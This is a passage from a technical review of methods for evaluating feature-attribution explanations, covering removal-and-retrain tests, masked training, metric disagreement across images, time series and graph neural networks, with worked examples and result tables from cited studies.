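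Retraining can also teach a network to recognize a class by which pixels were removed. In *A Dual-Perspective Approach to Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) blacked out 5% of each training image in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. The black spot was near the edge, and its position depended on the class. The objects remained visible, but the network learned to look for the spot instead, and it classified only 32% of ordinary test images correctly, compared with 89% for a network trained normally.

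### Filling the gap less visibly

Real explanations can leak the label in the same way. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, give the example of a model that decides whether an object is on the left or the right. A good explanation highlights the object, so ROAR removes those pixels, which leaves a hole on that side. The retrained network can then infer the side from the position of the hole, so its accuracy doesn't fall and the good explanation gets a poor score.

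They express the leak with mutual information, written I, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For the class C, the mask M that marks the removed pixels and the filled-in image x′,

I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

The left side determines how accurate a retrained network can be. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixel values, which is what the tester wants to measure. The second is the information the mask's shape carries about the class. The third offsets the second, but it vanishes if the network can detect exactly where the mask was, as it can with a solid grey patch. Rong and colleagues therefore fill each removed pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise, which makes the mask hard to detect.

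Testers can remove the most important pixels first or the least important first, and the two orders had often ranked explanation methods very differently. Rong and colleagues developed a procedure called ROAD (RemOve And Debias), which fills in the removed pixels in a new way, and the two rankings then agreed much better. The rankings also changed little when they skipped retraining the model, which reduces computation by up to 99% and lets testers evaluate the original model.

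ROAD did not remove every bias. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023, revised 2026), Song, Cha and Seo blurred importance maps without using the model or the image. Blurring cannot add information about the model, yet it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD score in 78. A second kind of smoothing improved them in 74 and 76 comparisons, respectively.

The likely reason is that blurry maps remove solid blocks, while sharp ones remove scattered pixels that can be inferred from their neighbours. Song and colleagues removed half of each image at random from photographs of birds and retrained. Accuracy was 71% when they removed separate pixels and 28% when they removed one rectangle, although neither choice was based on a model.

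They also prove that a map can improve its score while losing all its information about the model. In one example, an image has two random pixels, and the label is the value of the first. The explanation marks each pixel half the time, depending on the model. If every map is replaced with one that always marks the first pixel, removing the marked pixel always destroys the label. The ROAR score is then as good as it can be, but the map no longer depends on the model.

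### Training the model on gaps

Another remedy is to include inputs with missing features in the model's training, so that such inputs are familiar to the model when a tester later removes features. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) calls this Counterfactual Training. It argues that a model's response to an unfamiliar input depends partly on the model's prior tendencies and on chance factors such as the training seed. Someone who asks why the model reached a decision expects an answer about the input, not about these influences. The paper does not claim that Counterfactual Training eliminates them.

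*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) applies the idea to RoBERTa, a language model already trained to fill in masked words. Masked fine-tuning trains the model for a task, such as classifying reviews, on partly masked texts as well as the complete texts used in ordinary fine-tuning, so that the mask token remains a normal input. Performance did not fall on any of 16 data sets, and a statistical test supported the claim that masked texts were no longer off-distribution.

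Masked training takes far less compute than retraining for every explanation method, but it has to happen before the test, so an auditor with access only to a finished model can't use it. Fine-tuning a copy would not solve the problem, because the copy may rely on different words from the original.

By 2026, developers had moved this requirement into the first stage of training. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, present Steerling-8B, a language model with about eight billion parameters. It learns by restoring text in which a random share of the tokens, anywhere from none to all, has been masked. The importance of token i for an output y is

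αᵢ = ℓᵧ(x) − ℓᵧ(x without i)

where ℓᵧ is the model's raw score for y, and "without" means that a mask token takes the place of token i. The model has seen countless texts with such gaps, so its answer is not a guess about an unfamiliar kind of input.

Under their formal definition of faithfulness, an attribution is faithful only with respect to a stated set of interventions, and it must meet two conditions. The first, agreement, requires the change that the attribution predicts for each intervention to match the observed change to within a tolerance ξ. The second, validity, requires that the model was trained on the interventions or explicitly prepared for them. A grey patch over a photograph would fail validity for most image classifiers, however well the predicted and observed changes matched.

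Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of comparable open models, which used roughly 2 to 16 times as much computation. This comparison cannot isolate how much masked training lowers performance, because the models differ in many other ways.

Redundancy is still a problem with this remedy too. If a review contains "superb" and "brilliant", and either word is enough for a positive label, masking one doesn't change the score, so both words get an importance of 0. Their sum predicts that masking both won't change the score either, but the score drops sharply. The attribution therefore satisfies agreement for single words but not for pairs. Under Madsen and colleagues' definition, the tester must at least state which of these interventions a claim of faithfulness covers.

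### How far the metrics disagree

With so many baselines, orders and corrections in use, a method's ranking can depend on the choice of test. Xu-Darme and colleagues demonstrated this with Fake-CAM, a map that does not depend on the model and marks everything as important except the top left corner. It had the best possible score on Average Drop, which measures how much the model's confidence falls when the tester hides the parts of the image marked unimportant, because Fake-CAM leaves almost nothing to hide. The same map came last of the nine they tested on deletion.

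The largest comparison for image data is LATEC, by Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*. It covers 17 explanation methods and 20 metrics, of which 11 measure faithfulness, six stability and three conciseness. Klein and colleagues applied them to photographs, three-dimensional scans and point clouds (sets of points that trace the surface of an object), with three data sets and three model architectures for each. This produced 7,560 combinations and 378,000 scores. They compared ranks because they consider the raw scores meaningless on their own.

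The ranks below are out of 17 and are for two-dimensional images. LRP passes the model's output score backwards through the network to the pixels. LRP Attention is a version for transformers, the architecture behind most language models.

| Method | Insertion | Deletion | ROAD | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 17 | 17 | 10 | 9 |
| LRP | 14 | 11 | 16 | 1 |
| LRP Attention | 4 | 6 | 1 | 17 |

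The best method is LRP Attention according to ROAD but LRP according to sufficiency. Part of this conflict comes from terminology, because sufficiency in this benchmark measures whether inputs with matching explanations receive the same label, unlike the ERASER formula of the same name. But the disagreement extends well beyond sufficiency. For four of the methods, including DeepLIFT and the removal method Occlusion, the metrics agreed significantly more than random rankings would in only about 27% of cases. The amount of disagreement varied little between data sets or architectures.

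Klein and colleagues recommend using many metrics and reporting each method's average rank and its spread. By this measure, Expected Gradients, a relative of SHAP, did best overall on faithfulness and stability. LIME and Kernel SHAP did badly on images and scans, where their results also depended heavily on how the tester had grouped the pixels. Averaging reduces the influence of one unusual metric, but it cannot cancel an error that many metrics share. Song and colleagues found that both ROAR and ROAD reward blurring, which suggests that such errors exist. The benchmark also compares methods only with one another, so the top-ranked method could still be unfaithful.

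### Soundness and completeness for image attributions

Most of these tests use only the order of the scores. Li and colleagues compare a map that scores three features 1, 2 and 3 with one that scores them 1, 1.1 and 100. Deletion removes the features in the same order for both maps and gives them the same result, although the maps assign very different relative importance to the features. Their own metrics, soundness and completeness, also use the size of the scores.

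Let I be the set of features that the model uses to make its predictions and A the set to which the explanation gives a positive score. Then

soundness = (attribution on features in both A and I) / (all attribution on A)

completeness = (predictive information in features in both A and I) / (all predictive information in I)

Suppose the bird model uses the wing and the beak equally, and an explanation gives 60 points to the wing and 40 to the sky. The explanation's soundness is 0.6, because 40% of the points went to the sky, which the model ignores. Its completeness is 0.5, because it gave no points to the beak.

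A tester doesn't know I in advance and has to infer it from the model's accuracy. For soundness, the tester adds pixels to an empty image in batches, starting with the highest scores, until accuracy reaches a chosen level. If a batch fails to raise accuracy by a set amount, its pixels count as misplaced. For completeness, the tester removes every pixel whose score is above a threshold and records how far accuracy falls. Both procedures fill in the missing pixels with ROAD's method.

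Li and colleagues first checked the metrics on artificial data with a known right answer. Moving points onto irrelevant features lowered soundness, and deleting points from relevant ones lowered completeness. They then changed the sizes of the scores in real importance maps while barely changing their order. The completeness curves for the original and altered maps differed by at least 0.50 on average and the soundness curves by 0.18, compared with less than 0.02 for deletion and ROAD.

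Different methods often did well on the two metrics. Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the region whose removal matters most, scored well on completeness. Grad-CAM, which builds a coarse map from a late layer of the network, scored well on soundness. Li and colleagues suggest that a doctor who must not miss any evidence should prefer completeness, while soundness matters more where false leads are harmful.

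Redundant features can also make this procedure misjudge an explanation. If the wing is already visible and either patch alone is enough for a correct classification, adding the beak doesn't raise accuracy, so the procedure may count the beak's points as misplaced even though the model responds to the beak. Li and colleagues recognise that a feature's contribution depends on which others are present. They add features in batches and stop before accuracy levels off, which reduces the problem but doesn't solve it.

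Li and colleagues use the terms completeness and soundness differently from the Singh framework. In that framework, an image method that returns a map for every photograph is complete, even if each map misses half the evidence. Li and colleagues' completeness concerns whether the explanation leaves out evidence. Their soundness is also narrower than the Singh framework's, which requires the model to behave as the explanation describes. It depends only on whether positive scores fall on features that the model uses. An explanation that gives 90 points to the wing and 10 to the beak therefore gets the maximum soundness score, even if the model weighs them equally.

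Li and colleagues also measure accuracy against the true labels rather than the model's own outputs. Suppose a model mistakes every photograph of a snowy field for a wolf because of the snow. An explanation that puts its points on the snow describes the model correctly, but their procedure would count those points as misplaced on these photographs, because the snow never helps the model predict the true label.

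## Time order and the evaluation of time-series explanations

A time series is a list of measurements in time order, such as a patient's hourly temperature or the voltage from a heart monitor. A tester can store it as one row of a table, with a column for each reading, and the removal tests from the lender's example will run. But unlike income and debt, neighbouring readings are usually close in value, so each reveals a lot about the other, and one reading alone rarely means much.

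A model may rely on a shape, its position or a frequency. Peter, Gumpfer and colleagues (2026), in *Software Frameworks for Explainable AI in Time Series Classification*, give examples of a shape and a frequency. In an electrocardiogram (ECG), a heart-conduction fault called right bundle branch block produces an M-shaped pattern that a cardiologist can see in the trace. In a recording of a spoken digit, no visible stretch of the waveform separates a woman's voice from a man's. They trained a network to tell the voices apart and explained its outputs. The importance scores were scattered across the peaks when plotted over time, but concentrated around the speaker's typical pitch when plotted by frequency. That pitch is 165 to 255 Hz for women and 90 to 155 Hz for men. A tester can't remove a pitch by replacing a few readings, because it runs through the whole recording.

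### What zero means in a series

Suppose a monitor raises an alarm whenever two neighbouring readings differ by more than 2. In all three series below, the third reading triggers the alarm. The tester replaces that reading with either zero or the mean of the series.

| Original series | Third reading set to zero | Alarm | Third reading set to the mean | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 4, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | no | 0, 0, 0.8, 0, 0 | no |
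| 10, 10, 14, 10, 10 | 10, 10, 0, 10, 10 | yes | 10, 10, 10.8, 10, 10 | no |
| 4, 4, 0, 4, 4 | 4, 4, 0, 4, 4 | yes | 4, 4, 3.2, 4, 4 | no |

Replacing the third reading with zero removes the spike in the first series. The second series has the same shape at a higher level, so the same replacement turns a rise of 4 into a drop of 10. In the third series, the reading is already zero, and that zero is the fault, perhaps from a sensor that cut out, so the replacement changes nothing. A tester who used zero would wrongly conclude that the third reading was unimportant in the last two series.

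The mean works on all three but fails on a trend. The series 0, 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 12 doesn't set off the alarm, but replacing its last reading with the mean, 6, creates a drop of 4, which does. Many testers first standardise each series by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. The mean is then zero, so replacing a reading with zero has the same problem with trends.

A tester could instead fill the gap with the average of the two neighbouring readings, which avoids artificial jumps but can restore the removed information. Suppose a second monitor raises an alarm when three readings in a row exceed 3, and the series is 0, 5, 5, 5, 5, 0. Averaging leaves either middle five unchanged and turns either outer five into 2.5, which still leaves three fives in a row. No single replacement stops the alarm, so every reading looks unimportant. The tester has to remove a longer stretch,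 and the choice of length also affects the score.

Some evaluations still use simple replacements. *NVExplain* (2026), which explains forecasts, replaces the most important past readings with the data set's mean for that channel and counts how many forecast steps pass a test of the resulting change. TimeSHAP passed on 99.1% of steps in one data set and 44.4% in another, while Integrated Gradients passed on 83.8% and 76.1%, so their ranking reversed.

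### Scores that depend on the class

In *A Deep Dive into Perturbations as Evaluation Technique for Time Series XAI* (2023), Schlegel and Keim compared 16 ways of replacing readings. On most data sets, no more than about 60% of the series changed label, whichever replacement they used. In *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions* (2025), Baer, Grau and colleagues suspected that the unaffected series might belong mostly to certain classes.

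They used the degradation score. The tester runs the deletion test twice, once replacing the most important readings first and once the least important first. The score is the average gap between the two probability curves over m steps:

DS = (1/m) × Σ [ p(least important first)ᵢ − p(most important first)ᵢ ]

It runs from −1 to 1, and a random ranking should score about 0.

With the first monitor, the score can depend on the class of the series. For the series 0, 0, 4, 0, 0, a good explanation ranks the third reading first. Replacing readings with zero stops the alarm at the first step if the top-ranked reading is replaced first, and at the fifth if it is replaced last, so the score is 4/5 = 0.8. For the flat series 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, replacing readings with zero changes nothing, so every explanation scores 0. The average score for the same explanation method is therefore 0.72 if 90% of the series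 are alarms and 0.08 if 10% are.

Baer and colleagues tested four data sets from a public archive. FordA, FordB and Wafer have two classes each, and ElectricDevices has seven. The series contain between 96 and 500 readings. They trained two kinds of neural network, ResNet and InceptionTime, on each data set and explained up to 300 test series per class with five attribution methods: plain gradients, Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad, Gradient SHAP and Feature Occlusion. They replaced 2% of the readings at a time, up to 50%, in six ways:

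- zero
- the average of the readings just before
- random noise with the series' own mean and spread
- random values between its minimum and maximum
- the same value with its sign flipped
- the maximum minus the value

They also tried nine constants from −2 to 2.

Replacing values with zero or the local average often gave the highest scores. Feature Occlusion, Integrated Gradients and Gradient SHAP usually did best, while plain gradients often scored around or below 0. But the choice of replacement could change the sign of a method's score. On Wafer with InceptionTime, Feature Occlusion scored 0.278 when the replacement was zero and −0.204 when it was noise with the series' own mean and spread.

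To measure the effect of class, they subtracted a penalty from the average score. With two classes, the penalty is half the difference between the class averages. If the classes are the same size, the adjusted score is simply the lower of the two averages. These are the results for Feature Occlusion on InceptionTime, with zero as the replacement:

| Data set | Average score | Class-adjusted score |
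|---|---|---|
| FordA | 0.205 | −0.001 |
| FordB | 0.103 | 0.015 |
| Wafer | 0.278 | 0.016 |
| ElectricDevices | 0.269 | 0.162 |

On FordA, the average of 0.205 therefore combines a score of about 0.41 for one class with about 0 for the other. Someone who saw only the average might think the explanations were moderately good for every series. ElectricDevices appears less affected, but its penalty averages the differences over all pairs of its seven classes, and Baer and colleagues warn that this may hide large gaps. The replacements with the best average scores often had the largest differences between classes.

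The study suggests that the networks had learned to associate certain values with certain classes. If zeros are typical of class 0, replacing readings in a class 0 series with zeros strengthens the prediction, even if the explanation picked the right readings. The results for different constants give this some support. A value of 0.5 often gave the best adjusted scores on the two Ford data sets, negative values generally gave negative scores, and the best constant varied with the data and the network. But no constant solved the problem on FordA, where the highest adjusted score was 0.010. The study didn't manipulate what the networks had learned, so the cause remains a hypothesis. It recommends reporting scores for each class and using several replacements that push the model towards different classes.

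### When the informative segment is known

Low scores for one class could also mean that the explanations really are worse for that class. Baer, Grau and colleagues investigated this in *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* (2025), using artificial series in which they knew where the informative segment was. Each series had 150 readings of random noise, with one pattern (a level shift, a pulse, a sine wave or a rising trend) added at a random position. In four data sets, the pattern was twice as strong in class 1 as in class 0. In the other four, it was twice as long, at 60 readings instead of 30.

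They trained ResNet and InceptionTime again and explained the outputs with plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and Feature Occlusion. Each explanation received two scores. One was the degradation score, with zero or random noise as the replacement. The other was a location score, which measures how well the highest-ranked readings match the known segment. It is the area under a precision-recall curve, which combines the share of selected readings that lie in the segment with the share of the segment selected. A longer segment is easier to hit by chance, so they rescaled the area:

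location score = (area − share of readings in the segment) / (1 − share of readings in the segment)

A random ranking scores about 0 and a perfect one scores 1.

The location score was higher for class 1 in seven of the eight data sets, while the degradation score was higher for class 0 in six. The contradiction is clear for Feature Occlusion on ResNet, in the data set where the classes differ in the strength of a sine wave:

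| Score | Class 0 (weaker wave) | Class 1 (stronger wave) |
|---|---|---|
| Location | 0.308 | 0.681 |
| Degradation, zero replacement | 0.561 | 0.231 |

Within individual classes, the rank correlation between the two scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.291, so explanations that located the segment better were only slightly more likely to score well on removal, and sometimes less likely.

Baer and colleagues conclude that a difference in strength or length is enough to produce class effects. Since the location scores also differ by class, they argue that the attribution methods themselves perform unevenly and that removal tests are not the only source of the differences. They explain the contradiction by noting that the location score measures whether an explanation finds the segment, while the removal score measures how sensitive the model is to replacing the readings the explanation ranks highly.

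The location score also tests soundness only indirectly, because it assumes that the model uses the whole segment. A network could recognise a level shift from its two edges alone. An explanation that marked only the edges would then be sound but get a poor location score. Baer and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that it explains the low scores on level shifts.

The degradation score has a different problem in this experiment. Every training series contained a pattern, so replacing all of it produces a series that belongs to neither class, but the network must still choose a label. If it labels patternless noise as class 1, removing the pattern from a class 1 series barely changes its output, however good the explanation. Baer and colleagues rule out a bias towards one class because the networks' accuracy exceeded 90% in all but one case. But accuracy on intact series does not show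 how a network labels series without a pattern.

### Metrics made for time series

Höllig, Thoma and Grimm (2023) argued in *XTSC-Bench* that metrics developed for other kinds of data could mislead when applied to time series. They pointed out that zeros and means may carry information, since "0 might be an informative anomaly". They also found that researchers defined and implemented the same metrics differently, which made published results hard to compare.

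The benchmark XTSC-Bench contains 60 artificial data sets with one channel and 60 with several. Each series comes from a known random process, and its label depends on whether a constant was added to or subtracted from a marked region. Because the process is known, the tester can replace readings with new values drawn from it, which are typical of that series. The benchmark then correlates the attributions for groups of readings with the resulting changes in output. Other metrics measure where the scores fall, how stable they are under small changes, and how many readings they are spread across.

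Höllig and colleagues compared 11 explanation methods and found no clear winner. All the methods were worse at locating the informative region when there were several channels. The benchmark's formulas came, with some adjustments, from Quantus, a general software library for evaluating explanations. The main change for time series was the replacement value. That solution relies on knowing the process that generated the data, which nobody knows for a patient's ECG, so it doesn't extend easily to real data. For real data, the benchmark draws replacements from a uniform distribution by default or lets the tester supply a baseline.

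To see how far software had progressed, Peter and colleagues searched GitHub in December 2025 and found six frameworks that met their criteria, three of which include evaluation metrics. Of the 52 metrics these three offer, 44 are compatible with time series, six work only on images, and two were made for time series. None was made for explanations in terms of frequency.

| Metric | Status |
|---|---|
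| Comprehensiveness and sufficiency (the ERASER formulas) | compatible |
| Pixel Flipping, which removes features in order of importance | compatible |
| Faithfulness Correlation, used in XTSC-Bench | compatible |
| ROAD and Selectivity | images only |
| Mask Information and Mask Entropy | made for time series |

"Compatible" means only that the software's makers state that the metric accepts time series. Peter and colleagues note that it is often unclear how far such metrics take time order into account. Some assume that each feature's importance is independent of the others, which is false when neighbouring readings or channels depend on each other. The two specialised metrics don't solve this problem, because they compare an explanation with a known correct region, which real recordings rarely have.

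*Introducing the Attribution Stability Indicator* (2023), also by Schlegel and Keim, describes one of the metrics that the frameworks leave out. It considers how closely the altered series correlates with the original, so a replacement does well if it changes the prediction but leaves the series largely unchanged. This discourages the artificial drop to zero in 10, 10, 0, 10, 10, but it doesn't determine which class the new values resemble.

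The review also found that two implementations of the same method can give different explanations. Peter and colleagues ran Integrated Gradients on 443 ECGs in two frameworks, using the same network, zero baseline and number of steps. The two sets of importance scores had an average rank correlation of −0.14, and in the example they show, only one version highlighted the M-shaped pattern. Four other methods gave identical explanations in both frameworks. A published score for Integrated Gradients may therefore apply only to the implementation that was tested.

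### The case for shared metrics

Some researchers see less need for separate metrics. *TimeSAE* (Oublal, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) presents an explanation method for time series and reports the same two scores for it on series and on tables. The method trains a sparse autoencoder, a network that converts each series into a short list of active patterns, called concepts, and then rebuilds the series from that list. To remove a pattern, the tester switches off its concept and rebuilds the series. This avoids inserting zeros and can remove a whole shape at once.

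Their faithfulness score is the squared difference between the model's output for the original series x and for the rebuilt series x⁻:

F = ‖f(x) − f(x⁻)‖²

The other score, AUPRC, is the area under a precision-recall curve, like the location score above but without the rescaling. The table compares TimeSAE with Integrated Gradients and TimeX++, an earlier method for time series, on hourly readings from an electricity transformer and on a census table.

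| Method | Transformer: AUPRC | Transformer: F | Census: AUPRC | Census: F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.418 | 1.36 | 0.381 | 1.38 |
| TimeX++ | 0.719 | 1.78 | 0.624 | 1.75 |
| TimeSAE | 0.741 | 2.12 | 0.701 | 1.84 |

The ranking is the same in all four columns, and TimeSAE also came first on three other tables, which held medical and wine data. Oublal and colleagues take this to confirm that their training objectives transfer beyond time series. The results are reasonable evidence that the method doesn't need time order to do well on these scores, but much weaker evidence that the scores measure the same thing on time series and tables, because a metric with the same bias on both would also produce the same ranking twice.

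Both scores leave room for such a bias. AUPRC requires a known answer about which features matter, and the description of the tabular experiment doesn't specify what served as that answer for a census record. F compares the original series with a rebuilt one, so any rebuilding error can raise the score even if the concept was irrelevant. The scale of F is also unclear. If the model's outputs were class probabilities, F could not exceed 2, yet TimeSAE averages 2.15 on a data set of human activities. The gap between 1.84 on the census table and 2.12 on the transformer readings therefore can't be read as a difference in faithfulness.

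Shared metrics are still useful for comparing methods on the same data, with the same model and replacement, but most don't account for time order. The degradation score uses only a ranking of the readings and the model's outputs, so it treats a series like a table row with separate columns. Suppose a third monitor raises an alarm whenever any reading exceeds 3. For the series 0, 0, 4, 0, 0, a correct attribution marks the third reading for both this monitor and the first one, which responds to jumps. The attribution scores 0.8 in both cases. The score shows that the third reading matters, but not whether the monitor responds to its height or to the jump.

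A tester can distinguish the two monitors by lowering the whole series by 4, to −4, −4, 0, −4, −4. The shape is unchanged, so the monitor that responds to jumps still raises an alarm, while the one that responds to height does not. This test works because all the readings measure the same quantity, whereas subtracting 4 from an applicant's income, debt and age would have no comparable meaning.

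## Sufficient and necessary parts of a graph

A graph consists of nodes and edges that join pairs of nodes. In a molecule, the nodes are atoms and the edges are chemical bonds. In a computer program, they can be blocks of instructions and the jumps between them. In *On the Consistency of GNN Explanations for Malware Detection*, Shokouhinejad, Higgins and colleagues (2025) classify such program graphs as harmless or malicious. For both molecules and programs, the graph is the model's input, and the explanation has to pick out the part that mattered.

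A graph neural network (GNN) assigns numbers to each node and updates them over several rounds. In each round, a node collects messages from its neighbours and combines them with its own numbers. In simplified form,

new value of v = φ( old value of v, Σ c(u,v) × message from u to v )

where the sum runs over the neighbours u, φ is a function that the network learns, and c(u,v) is the weight of each message. After the last round, the network pools all the nodes into one output.

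Deleting one edge therefore changes many calculations. Two nodes lose a neighbour, their new values alter the messages they send in the next round, and the change spreads. In many networks the weights also depend on how many neighbours a node has, so the remaining messages get larger weights. Suppose a node averages messages of 3, 6 and 9, which gives 6. Deleting the edges that carry the 6 and the 9 changes the average to 3, but keeping the edges and setting those two messages to zero gives 1, because the node still divides by three. Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?*, point out that "removing an edge" can mean either procedure.

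### Fidelity+ and Fidelity−

The usual explanation of a GNN's output is a subgraph, a selection of nodes and edges that supposedly produced the output. Many methods score every edge and keep the highest. Testers then compute two scores. If p(G) is the model's probability for the class under study, given the graph G, and S is the explanation,

Fidelity+ = p(G) − p(G without S)

Fidelity− = p(G) − p(S)

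averaged over many graphs. These are the ERASER formulas for comprehensiveness and sufficiency, applied to graphs. A high Fidelity+ means that S is necessary, and a low Fidelity− means that it is sufficient. *A Survey of Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (2022) also gives a combined score, the harmonic mean of Fidelity+ and 1 − Fidelity−. Scores of 0.8 and 0.1 combine to 0.85.

The names Fidelity+ and Fidelity− are unreliable. *QGShap* (2025) uses Fidelity+ for keeping the important nodes and Fidelity− for removing them. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthy Graph Neural Networks* (2022) describes Fidelity+ as similar to the insertion test for images.

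Papers also differ in how they treat the sign of the difference. *Evaluating and Improving Graph-based Explanation Methods for Multi-Agent Coordination* (Kailas, Jain and Ravichandar, 2025) takes absolute differences, while *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* (Tai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) records only whether the predicted label changes. Suppose a model is 60% confident in a class given the whole graph and 90% confident in the same class given the subgraph. Fidelity− is then −0.3 by the formula above, 0.3 as an absolute difference and 0 as a label change. If another graph scores +0.3 by the formula, the signed average is 0, the same as for a perfect explanation.

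*Towards Faithful Graph Explanations with Synergistic Edge Effects via Granular Balls* (2026) reports Fidelity+ minus Fidelity−, averaged over several subgraph sizes. An explanation with scores of 0.9 and 0.5 therefore gets the same result as one with scores of 0.4 and 0.

Di Mauro and colleagues tested whether the removal procedure affects which explanation scores better. They used Integrated Gradients to build two rankings of the edges, one for each procedure, and scored both rankings under both procedures. The study covered nine data sets and three network designs, with 40 trained models for each combination. One design, GIN, adds up the messages, and there the two procedures gave the same results, as the researchers had proved. The other two designs reweight the messages. In 10 of the 11 usable combinations, the gap between the two rankings depended on the procedure, and in nine, each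 ranking scored better than the other under the procedure used to build it. An explanation method can therefore score better just because the tester removes edges the same way the method does.

### When the kept part falls apart

Keeping only the explanation can produce a graph unlike any in the training data. For example, a molecule might be a chain of six atoms, A–B–C–D–E–F. Atoms A and B form one chemical group, E and F form another, and a molecule is active only if it has both groups. Every training molecule is in one piece and has at most six atoms.

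Two networks could learn this task in different ways. In a relay network, the atoms in each group send out a marker, and their neighbours pass it on for three rounds. The network outputs "active" if any atom has received both markers. A tally network ignores the bonds and checks whether both markers occur anywhere in the molecule. Both networks give the same output for every connected molecule of this size, because three rounds are enough for the markers to meet.

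Suppose the explanation consists of the two groups, A–B and E–F.

| Input | Relay network | Tally network |
|---|---|---|
| Whole chain | active | active |
| Explanation removed, leaving C–D | inactive | inactive |
| Only the explanation, A–B and E–F | inactive | active |

If "active" counts as 1 and "inactive" as 0, Fidelity+ is 1 for both networks. Fidelity− is 0 (the best score) for the tally network and 1 (the worst) for the relay network. The relay network needs C and D to connect the groups, so its score is not simply an error. But the networks differ only when a molecule is in pieces, and training never determined what either should do then.

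A method that keeps the highest-scoring edges regardless of their location can produce fragments. Shokouhinejad and colleagues' alternative, Greedy Edge-wise Composition, builds a better-connected subgraph from high-scoring edges. In the chain, however, the only connected subgraph that contains both groups is the whole molecule.

A connected explanation can also be off-distribution. In MUTAG, a dataset of molecules tested for whether they cause mutations, the accepted explanation is often a nitro group, NO₂. This group has only two edges in the graph and is far smaller than any molecule in the dataset.

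Tai and colleagues' experiments show how much this can affect a score. They studied self-interpretable GNNs, which select a subgraph and base their prediction on it. If such a network runs again on the subgraph it selected, it may select a different one, which the researchers call self-inconsistency. Their remedy lowers the scores of edges whose importance changes between the two runs. With a network called CAL on an artificial data set, keeping only the adjusted explanation changed 17.6% of the labels. The researchers then retrained only the final classifier for ten passes through the data to adapt it to the adjusted explanations. The explanations stayed the same, but the figure fell to 1.5%.

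CAL is unusual because it makes its final prediction from the full graph, and the retrained classifier is strictly a different model. Tai and colleagues expect Fidelity+ to be affected more than Fidelity− in self-interpretable networks, because these networks process selected subgraphs during training but never learn to encode what is left over.

### Robust fidelity

An earlier repair avoids retraining. Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks*, change only a small, random part of the graph at a time:

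robust Fidelity+ = p(G) − p(G without a random share α₁ of the edges in S)

robust Fidelity− = p(G) − p(S plus a random share α₂ of the other edges)

The tester averages the results over many random draws. Setting α₁ to 1 and α₂ to 0 gives the original scores. Zheng and colleagues set α₁ to 0.1 and α₂ to 0.9, with 50 draws. With these values, each of the three bonds outside the explanation in the six-atom chain is kept with probability 0.9, so all three are kept with probability 0.73. The relay network's Fidelity− improves from 1 to 0.27, while the tally network's stays at 0.

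Zheng and colleagues tested the scores on four data sets with known explanations, most of them shapes planted in artificial graphs. They damaged each explanation by dropping some of its edges and adding irrelevant ones, then compared the scores with the amount of damage. Fidelity+ should fall as the damage grows, so the ideal rank correlation is −1. GCN is one of the designs that weight messages by the number of neighbours.

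| Data set | GCN, original | GCN, robust | GIN, original | GIN, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree-Cycles | 0.229 | −0.990 | 0.200 | −1.000 |
| Tree-Grid | 0.095 | −1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| BA-2motifs | −0.924 | −1.000 | −0.838 | −1.000 |
| MUTAG | −0.190 | −1.000 | −1.000 | −1.000 |

The original score had the wrong sign in four of the eight cases. The robust score was almost perfect in seven and exactly backwards in one. Zheng and colleagues suspect that the network in that case had generalised poorly.

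These correlations show little about how the scores respond to explanations that are too large. Zheng and colleagues calculated them separately for each level of added edges and then averaged them, so the averages mainly show how the scores respond to missing edges. They acknowledge that an explanation consisting of the entire graph still gets the best possible score, and that their method cannot fix this.

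### Bloated subgraphs

The relay network shows why larger explanations score better on Fidelity−. Adding C and D to the explanation improves its score from 1 to 0, although the explanation now selects the whole molecule and doesn't identify which part matters.

Tai and colleagues' results on Mutagenicity, another molecular dataset, have the same problem. In their set-up, GAT is a self-interpretable network with no penalty for large explanations, and SMGNN has one. Consistency training is an earlier method that teaches a network to select the same subgraph when it runs again. The last column shows how well the edge scores separate the edges people marked as important from the rest.

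| Network | Edge weight kept | Labels changed when only the explanation is kept | Agreement with annotations (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAT | 89% | 0.37% | 91.7% |
| GAT with consistency training | 99.99% | 0.00% | 81.8% |
| SMGNN | about 20% | 1.72% | 98.1% |
| SMGNN with consistency training | 10% | 0.61% | 98.3% |

The explanations with the best Fidelity− scores keep practically everything and agree least with the annotations. An explanation that keeps 99.99% of the edge weight has hardly selected anything. The last row is more encouraging because the subgraph is small and few labels change.

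### Scoring explanations by generalisation

In *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Zhang, Betala and Agarwal (2026) propose replacing fidelity with a test of whether an explanation helps a new network generalize to unfamiliar graphs. They reason that the true cause of a label, such as a chemical group, should still predict the label when other properties of the molecules change.

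The procedure has three steps:

1. Find the connected pattern that an explanation method highlights most often, and mark every occurrence of it.
2. Train a new GNN with a penalty that discourages it from responding to unmarked nodes.
3. Test it on graphs from a different range of some property, such as heavier molecules, and compare it with a GNN trained without the penalty.

The Explanation Generalization Score (EGS) is the percentage improvement:

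EGS = 100 × (guided accuracy − ordinary accuracy) / ordinary accuracy

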